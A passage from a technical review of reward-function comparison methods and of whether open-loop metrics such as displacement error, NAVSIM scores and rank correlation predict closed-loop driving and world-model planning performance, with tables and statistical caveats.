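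Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, had already addressed part of this problem with DARD, which uses a model of the environment to stay close to transitions in the training data, but Skalse and colleagues showed that impossible transitions can still affect DARD. STARC distances avoid those transitions but require the value function $V$. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating $V$ can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, a step that direct comparison was meant to avoid.

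Their own method, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the first step so that it works with whichever transitions the data contains. They tested it in environments ranging from simple grids to the strategy game StarCraft II. Compared with the earlier distances, it gave smaller distances between rewards inferred from the same agent and larger ones between rewards inferred from different agents. This helps identify which agent produced some behaviour, but it isn't evidence that any of the inferred rewards is correct, because two inferences from the same agent can share a mistake.

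All these distances compare a learned reward with a second reward function, and they can show that the learned reward is right only if the second one is the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* acknowledges that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. It suggests grouping reward functions learned with different methods or data, on the grounds that a larger group is more likely to be correct. This helps only if the methods make different mistakes. If the driver avoids a toll and none of the methods has a feature for tolls, the learned rewards can agree with each other and still be wrong.

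### Good fit with the wrong incentives

Some recent work reports how well a method fits behaviour separately from how well it recovers the incentives behind that behaviour. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) infer a hidden payment rule, such as a congestion charge, from the actions of several simulated agents that are learning to respond to it. They note that a method can fit those actions well and still recover the wrong incentives, so they use two further measures.

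The first measure is the error in payoff differences. If agents make mistakes in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes, these differences can be inferred from how often they choose each action. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change any choice, so it doesn't count as an error.

The other measure is a prediction test. An and Du change how fast the agents learn and how much they explore, then simulate them under the true and inferred rules and compare the actions. In games with up to 300 agents, the error in payoff differences became very small at every size, but the prediction error grew with the number of agents. When the method assumed the wrong learning behaviour, its predictions were poor even in small games. A single fit score would not reveal either problem.

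Flanigan and Si give a more extreme case, in which a perfect fit leads to nearly the worst possible decisions. Someone wants a rule for allocating two benefits between a relative and a stranger. They mainly want each person to get one (weight 0.9), but slightly favour the relative (weight 0.1). The learning algorithm uses their answers to questions about one benefit at a time. Equality gives no reason to choose either person for a single benefit, because the fair choice depends on who gets the other. The answers therefore reflect only the preference for the relative.

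An objective that counts only benefits to the relative fits every answer, and maximizing it gives the relative both benefits. Its regret is 0.85, close to the worst possible. More questions of the same kind would not help, because the answers don't depend on the desire for equality. The algorithm would have to ask about the whole allocation.

### When behaviour is enough

None of this matters much to someone who wants a system to act like the demonstrator in the same environment. McKinney and colleagues concede that if a policy works well enough there, its owner can keep the policy and discard the learned reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee is useful in the same way, although it depends on including the right features.

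Matching the probabilities of whole trajectories gives a stronger guarantee because it doesn't depend on a list of features. Suppose reassigning 5% of a planner's trips would make its route frequencies match the driver's. The true costs of the five routes range from 12 to 22, so the average costs of the planner and driver can differ by at most 5% of 10, or 0.5. The same reasoning applies to tolls, deadlines or anything else that depends on the route, even if nobody measured it.

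Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this kind of match as the goal for imitation in the same environment. They treat recovering the reward as a separate goal, which matters, for example, when the reward has to work in a new environment. They measure the match with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average log-probability that the expert's policy gives to the expert's trajectories minus the average that the learned policy gives to them. For rewards that are linear in known features, they proved that both this divergence and the squared error in the reward weights shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, apart from any mismatch that remains because no reward in the model fits the expert.

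They also proved that, with enough demonstrations, the divergence between the learned policy and the best one the model allows is equivalent to the squared weight error, up to constant factors. This only seems to contradict the rest of the evidence, because their weight error counts each mistake according to how much it affects behaviour in the training environment, and they assume that every weight affects behaviour there. In a city without tolls, the weight on tolls has no effect, so the assumption fails and the demonstrations give no information about that weight. The model also assumes that the expert chooses partly at random, so it doesn't fit someone who always takes route A.

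Scoring a planner only on behaviour also gives it no credit for doing better than the demonstrator. A driver who makes mistakes in the way the maximum-entropy model assumes takes route A on 86% of trips and has an average true cost of 12.31. A planner that always takes A has a cost of 12, but its route frequencies differ from the driver's by 14 percentage points. A planner that copied the driver's mistakes exactly would get a perfect behaviour score, despite having the higher average cost.

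## Testing whether a metric predicts performance

An evaluator who wants to use an agreement score as an easier substitute for measuring performance can check whether the two correlate. This requires several policies that the evaluator can both score and run.

1. Gather the policies, including some as close in quality as those the metric will have to choose between.
2. Score each policy with the cheap metric.
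3. Let each policy act and measure how well it does, repeating the runs if chance affects the result.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between score and performance.
5. List the pairs of policies that the two measures put in opposite orders.
6. State how many policies the correlation rests on.

The route example can be used to test Kendall's tau. Suppose roadworks close route A one day in ten, and four planners differ only in how many minutes of driving they count as equal to one turn.

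| Minutes per turn in the planner's objective | Tau | Average true loss per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (objective 1) | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 10 (objective 2) | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Spearman's rho between tau and performance is 0.5. Objectives 1 and 2 are the only pair whose order by tau is the opposite of their order by performance. Objective 1 has the higher tau but loses nine times as much as objective 2.

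Four planners are far too few to conclude anything about tau in general. If two rankings of $n$ policies are unrelated, rho has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four policies, 0.38 for eight and 0.2 for 26. Simulating more days would measure each planner's loss more precisely but wouldn't add planners. The Gran Turismo test by Ma and colleagues was a similar check that used reward functions instead of planners.

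### Displacement error

Researchers have run several such tests in automated driving. In *open-loop* evaluation, the planner receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The evaluator compares this path with the recording, then moves to another recorded moment regardless of what the planner proposed. In *closed-loop* evaluation, a simulated car follows the plan, and the planner has to continue from wherever the car ends up.

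The traditional open-loop metric is *displacement error*, the average distance between planned and recorded positions. If $p_t$ is the planned position at time $t$ and $\hat p_t$ the recorded one,

$$\text{average displacement error} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert p_t - \hat p_t\rVert$$

*Final displacement error* uses only the last position. Both are easy to compute from a recording, and displacement error is still used. *WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026) reports it alongside a collision rate for two planners driving through motorway roadworks.

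Displacement error penalises safe alternatives to what the driver did. Suppose a driver overtakes a slow van. One plan stays safely behind the van and is 1, 3, 6 and 10 metres from the driver's position after one, two, three and four seconds. Another plan follows the driver's path but pulls out slightly late and clips the van, with errors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 metres. The average displacement error is 5 metres for the safe plan and 0.5 metres for the plan that crashes. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a planner that chooses a safe lane and scores badly because the human chose a different one.

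Displacement error also tests a planner only in states that the human driver reached. A small steering error adds little to the score, and the next test begins with the car back on the recorded path. On a real road, the next plan would begin wherever the error had left the car, perhaps in a position that the training data doesn't cover. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LaWanle* for a planner called garage. When they placed the car at recorded positions inside junctions, the planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on by itself, the figure was 12%.

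### Learned and rule-based planners change places

The best-known evidence against displacement error comes from nuPlan, a benchmark with a simulator and 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark's open-loop score combines errors in position and heading. Its closed-loop score depends on progress, safety margins, speed limits and comfort, not on how closely the car follows the human's path. Causing a collision, leaving the road or making no progress can reduce the closed-loop score to zero.

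Dauner and colleagues compared planners on both scores in 2023. These are three of their results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 42 | 92 |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | Rule-based | 38 | 77 |

IDM follows its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. PDM-Closed simulates several possible paths and takes the one that scores best. Both drive much better than PDM-Open, even though PDM-Open's open-loop score is more than twice as high as either of theirs.

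The comparison somewhat favours the rule-based planners. PDM-Closed selects its paths using a score much like nuPlan's evaluation score, and Karnchanachari and colleagues point out that IDM may benefit from simulated traffic that also follows IDM.

Learned planners have improved since 2023, but open-loop scores are still an unreliable guide to how well they drive. Gao and colleagues cite a newer test with 28 kinds of safety-critical event, in which planners with better open-loop scores did not reliably drive better. The best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases, compared with 81% for a rule-based one. Guan, Liu and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that displacement errors alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

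A similar problem affects programs that predict where other road users will go. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several predictors to two planners in nuPlan's simulator. Predictors with a smaller displacement error did not always lead to better driving, and some versions with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well as the originals or better. One reason is that a planner uses a new prediction at every step, so consistency between successive predictions matters, but benchmarks usually score only one prediction per scene.

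### How NAVSIM scores a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation. The planner sees one recorded moment and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The score is

$$N \times D \times \frac{5E + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

- $N$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise.
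- $D$ is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it leaves.
- $E$ is the car's progress as a share of an estimated safe maximum.
- $T$ is 1 if the car always keeps enough time to avoid a collision and 0 otherwise.
- $C$ measures comfort.

A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores $(4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92$. In the overtaking example, the plan that stays behind the van could get a good score, while the one that clips it gets zero. The recordings supply only the starting points and the traffic. The formula does not include distance from the human's path, so the score no longer measures agreement with a demonstration.

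The choice of scenes matters as much as the formula. Most recorded driving is so simple that a planner which just kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for the human drivers. The developers removed scenes where this planner scored above 80% or the human scored below 80%. On the remaining scenes, the planner scored 22% and the humans scored 95%.

The new score was validated on 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners, run in nuPlan's simulator on 396 scenarios of 15 seconds each. It correlated better with closed-loop performance than nuPlan's displacement-based score did, both overall and within each type of planner. Switching the traffic from recorded movements to IDM made little difference to the correlations, so IDM traffic probably doesn't explain much of the reversal that Dauner and colleagues found.

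The 151 planners belong to only five types, and the 114 learned planners are variants of two designs, with different inputs, sizes and training data. NAVSIM's score also reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so some of the agreement comes from their shared scoring rules. A more independent test needs a different simulator with its own scoring rules.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Bench2Drive is a suitable comparison because it runs planners on 220 short routes in a separate simulator, CARLA, where other vehicles react to the planner's car. Its driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) gathered published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete data on both benchmarks.

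| Planner | NAVSIM total | NAVSIM progress | NAVSIM collision avoidance | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
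| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| **Spearman's rho with driving score** | **0.90** | **0.83** | **0.45** | |

NAVSIM's total score puts 25 of the 28 pairs in the same order as Bench2Drive. In the other three, NAVSIM ranks SafeDrive above VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, and DriveSuprim above SparseDriveV2.

Displacement error had no clear relation to the driving score in a separate set of seven planners. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt are in both sets, with displacement errors of 0.73, 0.82 and 0.92 metres. Ranking them from lowest to highest error reverses their order by driving score, while NAVSIM's total score ranks all three correctly.

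Eight planners are enough to show that the total score is related to driving performance, but not how closely. A rough 95% interval for its rho is 0.4 to 0.99. The intervals are about 0.2 to 0.98 for progress and −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance, so the data does not establish that progress is the better predictor. Leaving out a single planner can change rho for collision avoidance considerably, from 0.45 to 0.16 without UniAD or to 0.67 without SafeDrive. The total score is more stable, with a rho between 0.86 and 0.96 whichever planner is left out.

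The difference between 0.90 for the total and 0.83 for progress is not meaningful. It comes from two additional pairs that progress ranks in the wrong order, UniAD with Hydra-MDP and WoTE with Hydra-NeXt. The progress scores in each pair differ by only 0.1 points, and reversing those two differences would raise rho for progress to 0.90 as well. Retraining the same planner can change its progress score by more than that, since *NAVSIM* reports scores from 78.1 to 79.3 across three training runs.

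Six of the eight planners score between 98.1 and 98.6 for collision avoidance, so there is very little difference to correlate with anything. The low correlation therefore doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor result on Bench2Drive to excessive caution, which the simulator penalises as driving too slowly. Their data doesn't support this very well. They used the version of the driving score that reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that unexpectedly beat it on Bench2Drive.

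The driving scores are also noisy. The same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and most published scores come from a single run. WoTE and Hydra-MDP are only 1.8 points apart, so another run could easily reverse their ranking.

The eight planners also differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. A team might therefore be able to use an open-loop metric to check whether a larger version of its own planner is better, even if it can't use the metric to compare its planner with a competitor's.

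### A later test on turns

A November 2026 test was much less favourable to NAVSIM. Gao and colleagues took 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct scenes from real drives. Four released planners produced successful plans on NAVSIM's own turns 86–95% of the time under a strict rule, but passed 9–68% of the simulator turns under a more lenient rule. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

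Five planners have a NAVSIM score for the same version that drove the turns:

| Planner | NAVSIM total | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Gao and colleagues' own planner | 88.5 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
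| **Spearman's rho with NAVSIM total** | | **−0.9** | **−0.6** | **0.6** |

The planner with the lowest NAVSIM score passed the most turns in two of the three simulators. But with only five planners, none of these correlations is reliably different from zero. Planners tend to do best in the simulator their developers used, which was AlpaSim for the bottom two rows and HUGSIM for the top two. This probably explains part of both the −0.9 and 0.6 correlations. None of the five was developed on Odyssey.

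The five planners' pass rates on AlpaSim and HUGSIM are also negatively correlated (rho = −0.7), so no open-loop score could predict both well. A validated metric may stop working when the test environment changes, just as regret can differ between two towns.

Further experiments showed that a small heading error can make a turn fail. Gao and colleagues used turns that three planners normally passed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance to the junction. Rotating it towards the more sensitive side made 18% to 32% of the turns fail, depending on the planner. Over the next ten metres, a heading error of 4° moves a car only 0.7 metres off course, so it would add little to the displacement error of a short plan. Correcting the heading of each plan made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while applying the same corrections in random directions made 3 succeed.

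### When better rank agreement means less success

Two recent studies of world models test whether rank correlation predicts performance. One takes its reference ranking from a simulator and the other from a slower version of the same model. Both measure success in simulation, and neither compares a planner with demonstrations.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, October 2026) studies a simulated disc that pushes small objects into coloured zones. The world model's encoder processes images, and its predictor estimates the effects of actions. In an extra training task, the model must work out which action connects two successive states. The researchers applied this task to the encoder's output, the predictor's output or both.

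One study measured rank agreement between a model's costs and the simulator's on 64 random action sequences in each of 30 scenes. It also ran a planner with each model on 400 trials.

| Extra training task | Rank agreement (rho) | Planner success |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and predictor | 0.84 | 36.8% |
| Encoder only | 0.88 | 29.0% |
| Predictor only | 0.03 | 1.0% |
| Both, but with shuffled actions | 0.00 | 0.3% |
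| None | −0.02 | 0.0% |

Across the five models, the correlation between rank agreement and success is 0.9. However, the only pair that rank agreement puts in the wrong order is the top two, and those are the only models anyone would consider using. The one with better rank agreement has a success rate 7.8 percentage points lower. The other three almost never succeed, and including them raises the correlation, as including the long detours did in the route example.

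The two measurements also cover different tasks. The researchers measured rank agreement on the easiest task, moving the disc to a zone, because random actions hardly moved the objects in the pushing tasks. The difference in success came from the pushing tasks, and it shrank to about 5 points when the researchers averaged over three training runs.

A metric may identify models that will fail at planning even if it can't rank the better ones. Strohm and colleagues measured how strongly each model's predictions depended on the action, relative to how much the predictions changed overall. Among 28 trained models, every one with a ratio below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that threshold, success rates ranged from 1% to 83%, so passing the check did little to predict how well a model would plan.

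In *SOAR* (November 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tried to make planning faster by computing only part of each predicted image. Their planner searches in the same way as those in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, but keeps the 10 best-scoring of 300 candidates in each round instead of 30. They proved that the planner will choose the same action if the faster model ranks all the candidates in the same order as the full model.

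A faster model can rank candidate plans in nearly the same order as the full model and still lead to fewer successes. On Push-T, a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, computing only half of each later image reduced the number of successes from 60 to 43 out of 96, although the median rank correlation between the faster and full models was 0.85. Li and colleagues calculated that correlation from only 16 of the first 300 candidates. A sample of that size contains, on average, about 0.5 of the 10 candidates that the planner keeps, so the correlation mostly measures agreement about candidates that the planner will discard.

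They had more success using a threshold. Before each decision, their program checked the 16 candidates and chose the setting that needed the least computation among those with a rank correlation of at least 0.9. If none qualified, it used the full image. This gave 56 successes on Push-T, compared with 49 at a threshold of 0.8.
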